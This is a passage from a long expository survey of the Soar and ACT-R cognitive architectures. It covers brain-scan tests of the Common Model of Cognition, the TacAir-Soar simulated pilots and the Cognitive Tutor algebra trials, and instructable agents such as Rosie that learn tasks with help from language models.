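The Common Model of Cognition specifies which of its components communicate but not how long each is busy, so it cannot predict scans in this way. In 2021 Andrea Stocco and colleagues, including Laird and Lebiere, tested those connections on scans from the Human Connectome Project, a large collection of brain data from healthy young adults.

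The original study used 200 people and six tasks. *The Role of The Basal Ganglia in the Human Cognitive Architecture* (Sibert, Hake and colleagues, 2021) describes the tasks and reuses the method. Participants looked at emotional faces, made choices that led to wins or losses, answered questions about stories and sums, inferred rules from patterns, watched shapes that seemed to interact socially, and compared items with those they had seen two steps earlier. Each task had an easier or more neutral version as a baseline.

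The researchers assigned working memory to the prefrontal cortex, procedural memory to the basal ganglia, long-term declarative memory to the hippocampus and the area around it, and perception and action to the sensory and motor cortex. They then used dynamic causal modelling, a method that estimates how activity in one region changes activity in another. In its basic form it assumes that

d*y*/d*t* = *Ay* + *Cx*

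Here *y* is the current activity of the five regions, *x* records which task events are happening, *C* gives each event's effect on each region, and *A* contains the connection strengths. Suppose perceptual activity is 1, prefrontal activity is 0.2, the connection from the perceptual region to the prefrontal region has strength 0.4, and prefrontal activity fades at a rate of 0.5. Prefrontal activity then grows at 0.4 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.3 per second. In an architecture without that connection, the 0.4 becomes zero and prefrontal activity falls. Further equations convert neural activity into a blood signal, and a fitting procedure adjusts the connection strengths until the predicted signals match each person's scans as closely as possible.

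The six rivals had the same five regions as the Common Model but connected them differently. In three, every signal passed through one hub, which was the prefrontal cortex, the basal ganglia or the temporal lobe. The basal ganglia version follows a proposal by Anderson but does not implement ACT-R. In the other three, signals moved up a hierarchy from perception to action, with the basal ganglia at different levels. The Common Model fitted better than these rivals across all six tasks. Wapstra, Ketola and colleagues (2022), in *Increased Basal Ganglia Modulatory Effective Connectivity Observed in Resting-State fMRI*, count twelve rivals instead of six, but from the same two families.

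*The Structured Mind at Rest* (Sibert, Hake and Stocco, 2022) later extended the comparison of the same seven architectures to scans of 168 people who were not performing a task. The scans were more than 10^250 times as probable under the Common Model as under any rival. This figure multiplies the results for all participants together, and corresponds to an average factor of at least 31 per person. An analysis that allowed different architectures to fit different people gave a 96.4% probability that the Common Model was the best fit for more people than any other architecture. This is still strong support, but much weaker than the first figure implies.

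### Few rivals and weak signals

Five regions allow 20 one-way connections and so about a million possible networks, of which the study tested only seven. The Common Model is essentially one of the rivals it beat, the network with a prefrontal hub, plus a direct connection from perception to action. The result supports that combination over a few alternatives, and one of the untested networks may well be better.

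Hake, Sibert and Stocco addressed this by using a different statistical method to infer connections from the task scans themselves. Sibert and colleagues report that the resulting network was more similar to the Common Model than to any of the rivals. This helps justify the choice of connections, but it still assumes the five components. Sibert and colleagues acknowledge that the regions they used leave out large parts of the brain, including networks involved in attention.

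A 2025 paper, *Less Than the Sum of its Parts*, posed a more serious challenge. Steffen and Sibert, one of whom had worked on the original research, repeated the comparison with 100 people on the social task, and the Common Model again performed best. They then tested how often it predicted the signal in each region significantly better than a flat line at the region's average.

| Component | People with a better fit than a flat line: Common Model | Six rivals |
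|---|---|---|
| Perception | 94 | 95–97 |
| Working memory | 54 | 48–58 |
| Action | 45 | 39–43 |
| Procedural memory | 9 | 4–9 |
| Long-term declarative memory | 5 | 5–10 |

The predictions fit better than a flat line in all five regions for only 2 people, and in three or fewer regions for 92. By this measure the rivals did about as well as the winner. The measure is coarse because it ignores how much better the fit is, and the method does not try to make the fit in each region as close as possible. But the method can work out when a region became active relative to the others only if the task has some effect there. Most of these scans showed almost no such effect for the two long-term memories, which are central to both Soar and ACT-R.

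Steffen and Sibert offer two explanations. The basal ganglia are small, deep and difficult to scan. They may also be equally active in both versions of a task, so comparing the versions would not detect them. Anderson and colleagues expected much the same, reasoning that rules fire all the time. Steffen and Sibert argue against dropping the poorly fitting regions, because leaving out a region that matters could distort the estimates for the rest. This is reasonable, but it means the theory rather than the data justifies keeping them. Other tasks may produce stronger signals than the social one did.

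The weak signals also make it harder to refine the model. In 2021, Sibert and colleagues compared several versions across six tasks. The version that fitted best in all six has the basal ganglia both influence the prefrontal cortex directly and control its input from other regions. On the social task, a version with only the input control did almost as well. Steffen and Sibert found that few people have a usable basal ganglia signal on that task, so such a small difference is hard to trust.

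Wapstra and colleagues ran a riskier test of the idea, comparing 70 people who had Parkinson's disease, which damages the supply of dopamine to the basal ganglia, with 41 who did not. Based on the model, they predicted that the basal ganglia's control over prefrontal input would be weaker in the patients, but it was stronger. The result is not conclusive, because nearly all the patients were taking medication for the disease.

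Better methods may help. Fales, Song and Lazar (2026), in *An MCMC-Based Method for Dynamic Causal Modeling of Effective Connectivity*, use a simpler model of blood flow, which lets them derive conditions under which the data can determine the connection strengths. It would be useful to check whether the Common Model meets such conditions. *Opportunities and Challenges in Applying Generative Methods* argues that researchers will need different methods as the Common Model gains components. The proposed modules for emotion and for self-assessment would raise the number of possible one-way connections from 20 to 42.

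### From human brains to general intelligence

The title of Stocco and colleagues' 2021 study presents the result as support for a common model of "human and human-like intelligence". But the network in the Connectome test only receives the times of the trials and predicts the rise and fall of five signals. It cannot recognise an angry face or infer a rule, so its success does not show that a machine with the same connections could do either.

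The human brain is a working example of general intelligence, which is a good reason to try copying its design. But a model of five components and their connections leaves out nearly everything a builder would need to know, including how the components represent knowledge and learn. The scans also don't show that other designs would fail.

Researchers also compare neural networks, including Centaur, with brain scans. They often use a single "brain score" to summarize how well a network's internal activity predicts a person's brain activity. The Transmitter's *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms* warns that these scores can mislead, because modern networks represent so many aspects of their input at once. An ACT-R model has far fewer ways to match a scan, so a match is better evidence of how people do a task.

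## Simulated pilots and mathematics tutors in use

Soar and ACT-R also have uses outside the laboratory. Soar's best-known application is TacAir-Soar, a program that flies simulated military aircraft. ACT-R's best-known application is the Cognitive Tutors, which teach school mathematics. Both applications went into use in the 1990s, and companies still sell their successors.

### Forty-eight hours of simulated flying

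Large military exercises on computer networks need far more aircraft than there are people to fly them. Typical 1990s software kept an aircraft in the air but left decisions requiring judgement to a person at a console. The University of Michigan and the University of Southern California began developing TacAir-Soar in 1992, with money from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to give each simulated pilot enough knowledge to make such decisions itself. People brief each simulated pilot before the mission and make any later changes by radio or data link, as they would with a human pilot.

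A mission breaks down into smaller tasks, much as moving a block does for the Soar agent with the gripper. To bomb an airfield, the agent has to reach a meeting point on time, follow a route at the right speed, deal with any threats and release its weapons. Other rules keep the agent's description of the situation up to date. Van Lent and Laird's *Learning by Observation in a Complex Domain* describes a rule that compares the current altitude with the planned cruising altitude and records when the two are equal. Any number of other rules can then test that fact. Because Soar reconsiders its situation in every cycle, an enemy fighter can interrupt the bombing run at any point.

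*Automated Intelligent Pilots for Combat Flight Simulation* (Jones, Laird and colleagues, 1999) reports that TacAir-Soar could carry out most of the missions that the US military flies in fixed-wing aircraft. Its largest test was Synthetic Theater of War 1997, a continuous 48-hour training exercise in which it flew all the US fixed-wing aircraft on about 700 missions. The program had more than 5,000 rules at the time. Jones and colleagues say that its innovation lay mainly in scale and integration. Many programs could follow a route or plan an attack, but TacAir-Soar had to do these things together, in real time, while communicating with other aircraft and accepting new orders.

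### A week among human pilots

The air force's RoadRunner exercise of July 1998 gave people more reason to watch individual aircraft closely than an exercise with thousands of simulated units does. Pilots in F-16 simulators trained for five days against human and computer-controlled opponents, and TacAir-Soar supplied additional aircraft on the pilots' side. Nielsen, Smoot and Dennison report in *Participation of TacAir-Soar in RoadRunner and Coyote Exercises* that TacAir-Soar made more than 200 flights, mainly to attack air defences and enemy airfields.

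The plan depended on escorts to keep enemy fighters away. When the escorts failed, the TacAir-Soar aircraft had to drop their missions and defend themselves. In the first two days they shot down more aircraft than the trainees did. The developers were pleased that the program could adapt in this way, but it was bad for the missions, because air defences that nobody had attacked were then likely to destroy the bombers. The trainees had caught up by the third day, and by the end of the week they had improved enough that the TacAir-Soar aircraft almost always reached their targets.

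A human pilot once lost the flight leader, joined a TacAir-Soar aircraft by mistake and flew alongside it until a controller intervened. The government wanted simulated pilots that people could not tell from human ones, and Nielsen and colleagues offer this episode as evidence, but it is weak because the pilot was lost and could see only an image of an aircraft. The detailed graphics also showed that TacAir-Soar corrected its course jerkily, which more casual observers had missed. The simulated aircraft could turn to avoid a missile but had no flares, chaff or jamming. Nielsen and colleagues report no controlled comparison with other software, and Nielsen was president of Soar Technology, the company bringing TacAir-Soar into military use.

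### Spoken orders and visible reasons

In a demonstration later known as COYOTE 98, human pilots led TacAir-Soar aircraft by voice. Commercial software turned the pilots' speech into text and the aircraft's replies into speech. A new pilot needed about five minutes to learn the vocabulary. TacAir-Soar could not understand arbitrary orders, but this mattered less because military pilots already use a standard set of short phrases on the radio.

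One of the pilots used the phrases loosely, and the simulated wingman drifted out of sight. When the pilot then told it to turn to heading 270, it asked for an authentication code and kept flying in the old direction. It turned and rejoined only after the pilot gave the right code. The developers joked that the wingman was a novice, but they could say exactly why it had behaved so oddly. It was following the official procedure for an order it could not verify.

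The agents had to be able to give such reasons. The developers linked the rules to the doctrine, documents and expert interviews behind them, so that anyone who doubted a manoeuvre could look up its source. Observers could also inspect an agent's decisions as it made them. The military experts could see the raw inputs but also wanted to know how the agent had interpreted them, so the developers added a display that showed the agent's understanding of the situation and the decision that followed from it.

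The agents also behaved sensibly in some situations that the mission briefing did not cover. When a simulated dust storm and low cloud covered an airfield, they broke off both final attacks because they could not see the target. But someone had to anticipate poor visibility and write rules for it.

### How a tutor follows a student's work

The Cognitive Tutors use rules to infer what a student is doing. Anderson's group at Carnegie Mellon began building tutors in the 1980s, partly to test his theory that a skill consists of production rules. If the theory is right, a program that contains the rules should be able to identify which one a student has just used and which ones the student still lacks.

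The first of these jobs is model tracing. The tutor has rules for the correct ways to continue a problem and further rules for common mistakes. After each step, it looks for a rule that would have produced what the student entered. Suppose the equation is 2(*x* + 3) = 10, and the student's next line is one of these:

- *x* + 3 = 5. This matches a rule for dividing both sides by 2, so the tutor accepts it.
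- 2*x* + 6 = 10. This matches a rule for multiplying out the bracket. The tutor accepts this as well and follows the student along this path.
- 2*x* + 3 = 10. This matches a mistaken rule that multiplies only the first term. The tutor can point out that the 2 also applies to the 3.
- 2*x* + 5 = 10. No rule produces this line, so the tutor marks it wrong without a specific explanation.

If the student asks for help, the tutor runs its correct rules from the current line and shows the hint attached to one that applies. Checking every step makes mistakes easier to diagnose. With only the final answer, the tutor would have to search through long combinations of rules, and several might explain the same mistake.

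Model tracing gives precise help with anything the tutor's designers foresaw. It cannot discuss an unusual idea, and it treats a student's correct step as an error if no rule covers it.

### Estimating which rules the student knows

The second job is knowledge tracing. Albert Corbett and Anderson published the standard method in 1995. For each rule, the tutor keeps an estimate *L* of the probability that the student knows it. The method also uses three other probabilities. *G* is the chance that a student who does not know the rule guesses the step correctly, *S* is the chance that a student who knows it slips, and *T* is the chance of learning the rule at each opportunity to use it.

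After a correct step, the tutor first revises the estimate with Bayes' rule:

*L*′ = *L*(1 − *S*) / [*L*(1 − *S*) + (1 − *L*)*G*]

After an error, it uses

*L*′ = *LS* / [*LS* + (1 − *L*)(1 − *G*)]

In both cases it then allows for the possibility that the student has just learned the rule:

*L*(new) = *L*′ + (1 − *L*′)*T*

Suppose *L* starts at 0.4, *G* is 0.2, and *S* and *T* are both 0.1. A correct first step raises *L*′ to 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.12), or 0.75, and allowing for learning raises the estimate to 0.775. An error on that step would have lowered it to 0.17. A second correct step raises the estimate to 0.945, and a third raises it to 0.989. Tutors commonly treat 0.95 as mastery, so this student would need three correct steps in a row before the tutor stopped giving problems that practise the rule. A mistake on the third step would have lowered the estimate to 0.72.

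The mathematics tutors use little of ACT-R. The standard formula for tracking what a student knows assumes that the student either knows a rule or does not, and never forgets it once learned. The formula leaves out activation, retrieval time and utility, and the tutors do not run a full ACT-R model of each student. Good results in schools therefore support dividing a skill into rules and teaching each one, but they provide almost no evidence about ACT-R's equations for memory.

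### The algebra trial

The largest test was a randomized trial of Cognitive Tutor Algebra I, published in 2014 by John Pane and colleagues at the RAND Corporation. It compared schools that used the course, which includes textbooks and classroom lessons as well as software, with schools that did not. The trial covered 147 middle and high schools in seven states, with over 19,000 students, according to the *2023 ESSA Math Research Report* (2023) from Carnegie Learning, which sells the course.

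In the first year, test scores in the two groups of schools did not differ significantly. In the second, students in the high schools that used the course scored about 0.2 standard deviations higher. That would move a student from the 50th percentile to the 58th, according to the Institute of Education Sciences, the research arm of the US Department of Education. The estimate for middle schools was similar but not statistically significant, possibly because the study had fewer middle school students.

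An effect of 0.2 is respectable for a course that ordinary teachers taught in ordinary schools. The second-year students were a new group, so a likely reason for the delay is that teachers needed a year to get used to the course, though the trial can't confirm this. A school that tried the course for only one year should not have expected a gain.

In May 2026, the What Works Clearinghouse, a federal service, found that the trial met its standards without reservations, its highest rating (*Effectiveness of Cognitive Tutor Algebra I at Scale*, 2026). It had given the same rating in 2016 to the high-school part of the trial, which covered 5,738 students. The ratings reflect how far readers can trust the comparison, not how large the benefit is.

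It is much less clear which part of the course produced the gain. Knowledge tracing is supposed to keep students on a topic until they have mastered it. But in *Mastery Learning in Practice*, Israni, Sales and Pane (2018) examined the software's records from the trial and found that students frequently moved on without demonstrating mastery. So the trial measured the effect of the course as schools used it, which was often not as its designers intended. The textbooks or the style of teaching may have contributed as much to the gain as the rules did.

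The results for geometry were worse. In an earlier randomized trial in eight high schools, which Pane and colleagues published in 2010, students who took the Cognitive Tutor geometry course scored 0.19 standard deviations lower than those who took the district's usual course. Many teachers had trouble with the teaching style the course required. In its 2016 summary of the research, the What Works Clearinghouse rated the extent of evidence as medium to large for algebra but small for geometry. A modest benefit in algebra therefore seems fairly well established, but the same benefit can't be assumed for every subject that has been broken down into rules.

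### What each new subject costs

Writing the rules takes an expert to organize and describe the knowledge and a knowledge engineer to turn that description into rules. Van Lent and Laird, writing while TacAir-Soar was in development, call this process difficult and time-consuming. They add that experts may be completely unable to describe what they know about skills such as flying a plane or riding a bike.

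Vincent Aleven and colleagues, who build tools for making tutoring software, cite estimates that each hour of instruction takes 200 to 300 hours to develop. At that rate, a course with 50 hours of software would take 10,000 to 15,000 hours, or roughly five to eight years of one person's work. Their tools let an author demonstrate solutions to particular problems instead of writing general rules, which they estimate reduces development costs by a factor of four to eight. The author still has to anticipate students' solutions and mistakes.

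Learning from recordings of experts could avoid much of the labour. Van Lent and Laird discuss an experiment by Sammut and colleagues in which a person flew a simulated Cessna along a fixed route 30 times while a computer recorded the instruments and controls about 20 times a second. A program trained on the complete recordings learned nothing useful. The researchers then divided the flight into seven stages and had the program learn a separate decision tree for each of the four controls in each stage. Together, the 28 trees flew the route from takeoff to landing more smoothly than the person had, but they were useless for any other route or type of aircraft.

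Van Lent and Laird wanted knowledge that would transfer better. In their Observo-Soar system, the agent works through the task in parallel with an expert, who tells it the current goal. When its rules would have led to a different action from the expert's, it treats the difference as a possible error and revises the rules. The expert does not have to explain everything, but an engineer still has to supply the terms the agent uses to describe what it perceives and does, and choosing those terms is a large part of understanding a domain.

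Little of the finished knowledge is useful elsewhere. Even within military aviation, the developers built a separate system, RWA-Soar, for helicopters, and rules written for algebra cannot be used to teach geometry. Most of the expense in both applications was in the knowledge. That expense is acceptable if thousands of students will take the same course or an air force will run the same kinds of mission for years, but it is a serious obstacle for open-ended tasks.

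### The successors in 2026

Soar Technology, now SoarTech, still sells simulated characters. The company says its current product, *AITeamMATE*, builds on the legacy of TacAir-Soar. Customers can use it to simulate teammates and opponents in exercises, to practise radio calls and to train medics to hand over casualties. In a product sheet, SoarTech (2022) claimed that the characters could learn new behaviour from instruction and simulated practice, and announced plans to combine their reasoning with deep reinforcement learning, which uses a many-layered neural network. The sheet is advertising, so it is hard to know how much of this works.

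The business's owner, Accelint, merged with a maker of antennas and sensors in May 2026 to form Lyntris, which has a role in more than 200 defence programmes, according to Via Satellite's *Vitesse Systems and Accelint Become Part of New Defense Tech Company Lyntris* (2026). The number of these that use Soar is not public. Academic researchers are still finding applications for Soar. The University of Michigan's list of Soar publications for 2025 includes an assistant for factory workers, a system that interprets missions for teams of drones, and a method for changing lanes in self-driving cars that combines Soar with deep reinforcement learning.

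Despite TacAir-Soar, many trainees still face computer-controlled opponents that act predictably, and instructors have to control much of these opponents' behaviour by hand. Neural networks have meanwhile made progress on the part of flying that experts find hardest to put into words. In 2020 a network that Heron Systems had trained by reinforcement learning beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights. These were close-range gun battles, with no formation to keep and no radio orders to follow, so they tested few of the abilities that TacAir-Soar had combined. SoarTech's plan to use both methods is sensible because they have different strengths.

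Carnegie Learning sells the descendant of the Cognitive Tutor as MATHia, and has added LiveHint AI, a chat-based helper that uses a language model. Unlike model tracing, such a helper can respond to questions in a student's own words and does not need a rule for every step, but it may do the exercise for the student.

In a study published in 2025, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested GPT-4 as a mathematics tutor with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. Students who could use an ordinary chat version did 48% better on practice problems than students without it, but 17% worse on a later exam that they took without its help. A second version, which gave hints instead of answers, raised practice scores by 127% and largely removed the harm on the exam, but produced no clear gain there. Teachers had supplied this version with solutions, common mistakes and advice on how to respond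 to them, much the same knowledge that a Cognitive Tutor has in its rules.

GPT-4 often got the mathematics wrong, but current models can solve school algebra without a teacher's solutions. They should also be able to predict many common mistakes, so the cost of covering a new subject has probably fallen a great deal. Developers still have to make sure the tutor leaves the work to the student.

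## Agents that learn new tasks from instruction and from language models

In the 1970s Newell's group tried to build production systems that would learn everything from instruction, and failed. Laird and his students have pursued the same idea in Soar since the 1990s. A programmer gives their agents general abilities, such as parsing sentences and asking questions. A teacher then explains particular tasks in simple English, without writing any rules. In more recent versions, part of the instruction comes from a language model.

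### Asking when stuck

*Flexibly Instructable Agents* (Huffman and Laird, 1995) describes Instructo-Soar, a robot agent that worked among tables, blocks and buttons. When the instructor told it to push a green button, it had no operator for pushing, so it reached an impasse and asked how. The instructor told it to move to the grey table and then to move above the button. It could not do the second step either, so it asked again, learned that smaller task, and then resumed learning to push the button.

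Because the agent asks whenever it gets stuck, the instructor does not have to plan the lesson or keep track of what the agent knows. Huffman calculated that an instructor can teach a procedure of six basic actions through more than 100 different sequences of instructions, and a procedure of seven through more than 400.

Learning the right lesson from an example is harder. Suppose an instructor teaches a robot to prop open an office door by telling it to pick up a red block and drop it beside the door. A program that memorized this would fetch a red block every time, but the object only needs to be heavy enough, say over five pounds, for friction to hold the door. Huffman and Laird's agent uses what it already knows to work out why each step helps to reach the goal. Chunking then builds a rule from only the facts used in that explanation, so the rule includes the object's weight but not its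 color or the fact that it is a block.

This works only if the agent knows enough to explain the step. When Instructo-Soar lacked that knowledge, it could put off the explanation, guess what was missing or ask the instructor. For example, when told to push a button to turn on the light, it asked whether pushing the button causes the light to come on.

Huffman and Laird listed the abilities an instructable agent should have, and Instructo-Soar lacked several. The instructor could not interrupt it, and it could not correct knowledge that was wrong rather than missing. It also asked questions only at an impasse, so it would never ask about a method that worked but was slow.

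### One lesson, step by step

Rosie, which Laird's group began developing around 2012, also has to learn what words refer to. *Acquiring Grounded Representations of Words with Situated Interactive Instruction* (Mohan, Mininger and colleagues, 2012) describes Rosie working with a robot arm, a camera and a table of foam blocks. To teach "red", the instructor clicks on a block in the camera image and describes it. A classifier outside Soar then labels new blocks by finding the stored examples they most resemble. The classifier provides the perceptual learning that Soar lacks, but only for the size, shape and colour of single-coloured blocks.

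Mohan, Kirk and Laird (2016), in *A Computational Model for Situated Task Learning with Interactive Instruction*, describe how the agent learns a task. The table has places that stand for a pantry, a stove and a garbage bin. Suppose the agent already knows the words for the objects and how to move one, but has never heard the verb "store":

1. The teacher types "store the blue cylinder". The agent searches semantic memory for this use of the verb and finds nothing. It saves a new entry that links the verb to a new operator, with a slot for whatever object the teacher names.
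2. The agent tries to apply the operator but does not know what would count as success, so it asks for the goal. The teacher answers that the cylinder should be in the pantry and the pantry should be closed. The agent adds both conditions to the entry.
3. The agent still has no rules for reaching the goal, so it asks what to do. The teacher tells it to open the pantry. It does so, adds this action to the entry, and asks again. The next two answers are to move the cylinder into the pantry and to close the pantry.
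4. Once it has reached the goal, the agent retrieves the starting situation from episodic memory and replays the actions on an internal copy, to work out why they succeeded.
5. Chunking turns the replay into rules. Some propose the actions in the entry whenever the task is to store something. Others prefer an action in the circumstances where it helped.

One of the learned rules would read roughly like this:

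> If the task is to store an object, the pantry is open and the object is not in it, then prefer moving the object into the pantry.

The rule is not specific to blue objects or cylinders. After one lesson, the agent could store any of the four test objects from any of four starting situations. If the pantry was already open, the agent did not open it again. The replay also removes unnecessary steps. If a teacher has the robot put a cylinder in the pantry before moving it to the garbage, the learned rules leave out the pantry step.

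Mohan and colleagues taught only three tasks, all in a simulation of the table, and the replay relies on programmers to supply a model of what each basic action does. Still, Rosie's lessons are closer to ordinary teaching than those of the ACT-R model that learned the radar game. That model started with complete instructions in memory and could not ask about anything missing.

### Sixty games and a patrol

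To learn a game, an agent needs new concepts as well as new actions. Kirk and Laird taught Rosie 40 games and puzzles, including Sudoku, the Tower of Hanoi and several kinds of solitaire (*Learning Hierarchical Symbolic Representations to Support Interactive Task Learning and Knowledge Transfer*, 2019).

To teach the goal of tic-tac-toe, the teacher sets up a board on which red has won and explains that three of the captured locations must be in a line. Rosie has no definition of "captured", so it asks, and learns that a location is captured if it is below a red block. Four locations on the example board meet this condition. Rosie can't yet identify which of the four possible sets of three is the winning one, so it asks about "in a line". The teacher says that locations are in a line if they are linear. Only one set of three fits this definition, and Rosie can now recognize the goal on other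 boards.

The second definition is little more than a synonym, because Rosie must already be able to detect that locations are linear. Programmers had also given it colours, shapes, sizes, spatial relations such as "diagonal", and functions such as counting and adding. All its new concepts are combinations of these.

Such combinations carry over well from one game to another. Kirk and Laird used a program as the teacher and presented the 40 games in 1,000 random orders, and Rosie learned every game correctly each time. Games usually took fewer words to teach when they came later in the order. Killer Sudoku, which adds sums to the usual rules, took less than a third as many words at the end as at the beginning. The Frogs and Toads puzzle benefited very little, because the only concept it shared with other games was "clear".

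"Clear" also had different meanings in different games. In one, a location was clear if nothing was on top of it, and in another if it had no mark. Rosie tried both meanings on the current example. The two meanings allowed different numbers of moves, so Rosie asked the teacher whether there were two possible actions or one. This question is efficient because a one-word answer settles the meaning. But Kirk and Laird tested this ability only in a few case studies, because they could not predict Rosie's questions well enough to write a program to answer them.

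By 2022 Rosie had learned more than 60 games and puzzles and had run on four physical robots. *A Demonstration of Compositional, Hierarchical Interactive Task Learning* (Mininger and Laird, 2022) describes how Rosie also learned to patrol a simulated barracks in a single training episode. That task included loops, conditions and reports to people, so Rosie can learn procedures as well as goals.

### What held Rosie back

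Rosie needs a knowledgeable teacher who pays close attention. In *Integrating Diverse Knowledge Sources for Online One-shot Learning of Novel Tasks*, Kirk, Wray and colleagues (2022) considered what it takes to teach the agent to tidy a kitchen. Rosie can work out how to get ketchup into the refrigerator, but only after someone has told it that ketchup belongs there. The teacher has to tell it where every other kind of object in the room belongs too. This is tiring, and it shifts the work of adding a new task from the programmer to the teacher.

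The teacher also has to use restricted English, because even Rosie, Laird acknowledges, cannot process unrestricted language. He also acknowledges that agents do not learn new tasks from scratch without the procedures and facts that come with Rosie. He gives Soar a "no" for common sense because its agents do not start with a large body of everyday knowledge. He leaves open whether adding this knowledge would be enough or whether Soar's memories and learning mechanisms are inadequate for it.

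Rosie also cannot form new abstract concepts by itself. When it meets an undefined word, it asks the teacher for a definition. A child who plays enough tic-tac-toe may notice that a position with two threats at once always wins. Rosie could probably learn this concept from a definition, but its learning method would not lead it to propose the concept. *Analogical Concept Memory for Architectures Implementing the Common Model of Cognition* (2022) partly solves this problem by adding a memory to Soar that learns concepts by analogy. The agent can use these concepts to recognize things and to choose actions. But according to the paper, researchers still have a limited understanding of how architectures of this kind acquire knowledge about the world.

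### Using a language model as the teacher

Language models contain a lot of knowledge about where things go in a kitchen, so Kirk and colleagues had their agent query GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. The agent sent a worked example about delivering a package, then stated that it was in a kitchen and could see a plastic bottle on the counter. GPT-3's output stated that the bottle should be in the recycling bin and listed the steps. The worked example made GPT-3 more likely to produce sentences that the agent's parser could handle.

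Many of the answers were still unusable or wrong. For a glass in the dish rack, GPT-3's first suggestion was to put it in the dishwasher, and a person had to reject this before the agent suggested the cupboard. Kirk, Wray and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Knowledge Extraction from LLMs for Task Learning through Agent Analysis*, then had the agent check the answers itself. They call the method STARS, for "Search Tree, Analyze and Repair, and Selection". It works as follows for each object the agent sees:

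1. The agent asks GPT-3 for a goal. Instead of taking a single answer, it follows several of the most probable continuations at once and collects a range of candidates.
2. It simulates what would happen if it used each candidate. It checks whether it can parse the sentence, whether it can see every object mentioned, and whether the robot can do what the goal requires.
3. If a candidate fails, the agent tells GPT-3 why. For example, it may object that it cannot see a cabinet, or that a dish rack is not something it can grab. GPT-3 then produces new candidates.
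4. The agent sends the surviving candidates to GPT-4 as a numbered list and asks which is the most reasonable.
5. If a user is supervising, the agent asks for a yes or no before it acts. If the user rejects every candidate, the user has to state the goal.

From there, the agent learns as before. It plans how to reach the goal, and chunking saves the result as rules.

Kirk and colleagues tested STARS with a simulated robot that had to tidy a kitchen with 35 objects, put away 15 groceries and clear 12 objects from a desk. They also removed parts of the method to see how much each contributed. The table shows how much of each task the agent completed without supervision.

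| | Kitchen | Groceries | Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier method, with a fixed form of prompt | 52.5% | 66.7% | 35.7% |
| Search tree only | 50.0% | 66.7% | 21.4% |
| Search tree and selection | 40.0% | 66.7% | 21.4% |
| Search tree, analysis and repair | 77.5% | 77.8% | 64.3% |
| All of STARS | 77.5% | 94.4% | 92.9% |

Collecting more answers did not help by itself, and neither did asking GPT-4 to choose among unchecked ones. The agent's checks and repairs made the biggest difference in the kitchen. Selection also helped a lot in the other two tasks, but only after the agent removed the unusable candidates. Most of these figures come from a single run. The researchers repeated only the full method, ten times for each task, and its results varied by about two percentage points, so the large differences in the table are probably real.

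The kitchen result was lower because the agent could not tell a clean mug from a dirty one. All the goals it used there were at least reasonable, but some were not what the experimenters wanted. When they told GPT-4 to assume that dishes on the table were dirty, that bottles and cans were empty, and that non-perishable food belonged in the pantry, completion rose to 92.5%. A better language model could not have guessed all of these assumptions, because some depend on the household.

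With supervision, the agent completed 100% of every task. This figure is less impressive than it looks, because a user who can reject bad goals and supply good ones should always get there in the end. The earlier method also reached 100% with supervision. The real improvement is in how much the user has to say:

| Words from the user | Kitchen | Groceries | Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| To introduce the task and its parts | 76 | 28 | 28 |
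| In total, earlier method with supervision | 403 | 92 | 184 |
| In total, STARS with supervision | 127 | 44 | 60 |

The total number of words the user needed fell by 52 to 68%, counting the words that introduce the task, which are the same for both methods. Without those, the user's words in the kitchen fell from 327 to 51, all of them one-word replies. When the user later asked for the same task again, the request took two words, and the agent completed the task from its learned rules without consulting the language model or the user.

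More than 70% of GPT-3's answers for the kitchen were unusable, and only 13% met all the requirements, including the user's preferences. Some answers failed only because they contained words missing from the agent's vocabulary, so these figures are a poor measure of the knowledge in language models. GPT-3 is also very old, and current models would probably make far fewer of the mistakes that the agent had to repair. The agent's checks would still be useful for facts about the particular room and robot, though a language model given images of the room could do many of them itself.

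Kirk and colleagues did not compare STARS directly with other robots that use language models, because those robots learn sequences of actions instead of goals. The experiment therefore shows that checking answers helps a Soar agent, but not that Soar checks them better than an ordinary program would. The task was also only partly open-ended, because the agent started with models of its actions and knowledge of which objects it could grab.

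### Having language models write the rules

In STARS, the language model supplies goals in English and Soar writes its own rules. *NL2GenSym* (Yuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) takes the more direct approach of having the language model write the rules, and tests it on 100 versions of the water jug puzzle. In the best-known version, the task is to measure out 1 litre using a 3-litre jug and a 5-litre jug. One solution is to fill the small jug and pour it into the large one, then fill the small jug again and pour until the large one is full, which leaves 1 litre in the small jug.

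In NL2GenSym, one language model reads a puzzle and writes Soar rules using passages from Soar's documentation. Soar then runs the rules. A second language model reads the record of the run and suggests improvements, and the first tries again. The system keeps the best sets of rules as examples for later attempts.

Without an example, the language models never produced a working set of rules. The table compares the other methods, and its last column gives the average number of decision cycles on the puzzles each method solved. The shortest possible solutions average about 8.

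| | Puzzles solved | Decision cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Simple rules written by hand | 84% | 27,019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with one example | 55% | 20,344 |
| Qwen-Max with one example | 66% | 20,670 |
| NL2GenSym with Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86% | 14 |
| NL2GenSym with Qwen-Max | 91% | 16 |

Feedback from running the rules seems to matter most. When Yuan and colleagues removed the model that suggests improvements, the success rate fell by 23 percentage points, and the solutions that still worked took thousands of times as many cycles as necessary. With the feedback, the smaller Gemini model did much better than the larger one without it.

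The contrast with handwritten rules is less meaningful. Those rules were deliberately basic, and they failed only on hard puzzles, where they reached a limit of 500,000 cycles. They also gave NL2GenSym its first example, so the system did not start from English alone. A slightly more careful programmer would have done far better, because two jugs of 7 and 9 litres have at most 80 combinations of whole-litre contents, and an agent that remembers which ones it has visited does not need thousands of steps. In its seventeenth round on one such puzzle, NL2GenSym found the rule against returning to earlier states. A language model that can discover this rule and write it in working Soar code is useful. But a puzzle with three kinds of move and a precise goal leaves out most of the work of describing a new domain, which the developers of TacAir-Soar had to do.

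Language models might also help researchers translate cognitive models between ACT-R and Soar, which would let them test whether a result depends on the architecture. In *Evaluating LLM Translation for Prompt-Enhanced ACT-R and Soar Models*, Ganeriwala, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried to translate a model of a simple counting task six times in each direction, using ChatGPT 3.5 and 4o. Experts corrected the results and sent the errors back to ChatGPT until the translated model ran and counted correctly.

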